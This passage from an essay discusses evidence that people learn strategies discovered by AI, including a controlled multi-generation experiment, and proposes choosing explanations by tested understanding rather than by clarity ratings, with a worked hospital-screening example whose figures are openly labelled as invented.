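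Playing against a machine is another way to test what people have learned. Lantz's *go lives* describes three games that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, which gave him roughly one extra move. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Without similar games from before AlphaGo for comparison, these results can't show how much of Shin's strength came from studying with AI.

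### An experiment with a control group

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,155 people to groups with or without machine players. Each person made ten moves through a network of nodes, gaining or losing points with every move. The best strategy was to accept several early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400. People tend to avoid such losses, and none of the 195 people in the first generation found the strategy. A small AI program found it after a few minutes of training.

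The study had 30 populations of five generations each, with eight players per generation. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They watched and copied that player's moves, then solved new networks alone.

In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, people still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines were gone. It died out in the other six. Only one person in the human-only populations discovered it. People in the populations that began with machines outscored those in the human-only populations by 405 points in the generation that could learn directly from the machines, and by 229 points in the last generation. The highest possible score was 2,650.

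In the populations that began with machines, 30 to 50 percent of people in each later generation also wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the control populations. These people could apply the idea to new cases and explain it, although the machines had shown them only moves. Unlike the chess study, this study can rule out practice as the explanation for the difference, because it had control populations.

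The strategy fits in one sentence, however, and the researchers chose the task after pilot experiments in which people found simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn ones that needed long, exact sequences. Many machine discoveries may be like the strategies people couldn't learn. Brinkmann and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

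### Selecting by tested understanding

Ninety percent of the people who could learn from a machine chose one, going by its score. In a computer simulation, machines gave later generations this advantage when learners copied the best performer, but not when they copied someone at random. A teacher's own score doesn't show how well others learn from it, though. Someone choosing between explanations could measure that directly:

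1. Recruit people like the intended readers. Assign them at random to one of the explanations or to a control group that reads an unrelated text of the same length.
2. Test everyone beforehand.
3. Show them the text, and ask how clear it was before they take another test.
4. Test everyone on new cases that the explanation doesn't cover.
5. Give other readers either a sound copy or one with a planted error, and count how many accept each.
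6. Choose the explanation by the results of the tests. Keep the clarity rating, but leave it out of the choice.

The flawed copies help distinguish understanding from trust. AlphaZero's moves are nearly always good, so a grandmaster who imitated its style without understanding it would do well on the later puzzles. Only a bad move presented as AlphaZero's would show whether the grandmaster could tell good moves from bad ones.

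Suppose a hospital wants to explain why most positive results in screening for a rare disease are false alarms. One explanation compares the test to a smoke alarm that goes off when someone makes toast. The other uses counts from 10,000 people, of whom 10 are ill and test positive and about 500 are healthy but also test positive. The new cases involve other diseases and error rates. The results in the table are invented and assume that 100 people in each group took the tests.

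| Text | Clarity (1–5) | Correct before | Correct after | Gain beyond control | Sound copy accepted | Flawed copy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | 4.5 | 40% | 52% | 4 points | 90% | 70% |
| Counting | 3.8 | 40% | 62% | 14 points | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated text | – | 40% | 48% | – | – | – |

The smoke alarm explanation gets the better rating, but readers learn less from it. They learn that false alarms happen, but most can't work out how common they are. Without the control group, the hospital would attribute a 12-point gain to this explanation, although 8 of those points come from taking a similar test twice. Because the hospital kept the ratings, it can also see that they would have misled it. After many such comparisons, it might find topics where ratings are reliable enough to use alone.

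### Noise, cost and teaching to the test

If individual gains have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 10-point difference between the explanations is then unlikely to be due to chance, but the smoke alarm's 4-point gain could be. With ten people per group, the standard error would be 11 points, and the test would be little help in choosing an explanation.

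Testing many drafts takes many readers. In the earlier model of a hundred drafts, suppose that a single reader's test result has random error five times as large as the spread in understanding between drafts. Averaging over 25 readers per draft reduces the error to the size of that spread, and the winner's expected understanding is 1.77. That takes 2,500 readers and does no better than ratings in the equal-spread case. With 100 readers per draft, the winner's expected understanding rises to 2.24. Adding raters can't achieve this if the same surface polish misleads them all, but a small test can easily be worse than a good set of ratings.

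A developer could save money by first using an AI student to reject most candidate explanations, as Schut and colleagues did, and then testing only the rest on people. Checkability training similarly uses a small model in place of a person. However, the AI student might reject explanations that would have helped people, since Hong and Roth found that AI students and people can learn very differently.

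Heavy selection can also favor explanations that teach to the test. If the hospital tries a thousand versions on the same ten questions, the winner may be one that gives away several of the answers. Drawing new questions from a large pool for each round makes this less likely. The hospital should also test the winner once more, with readers and questions not used in the selection, because the winning score will usually be partly luck.

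A delayed test is useful because right after reading, people may still remember an example well enough to imitate it, and because methods that make learning feel slow sometimes help only later. At the Air Force Academy, later courses served as a delayed test a year after calculus. Professional Go games also come fairly close to a delayed test on unseen cases, since players study with a program beforehand but play without it. In an experiment, some people won't return for the second test. If weaker readers drop out because one explanation bores them, that explanation's average will look better than it should, so researchers have to report how many people dropped out of each group.
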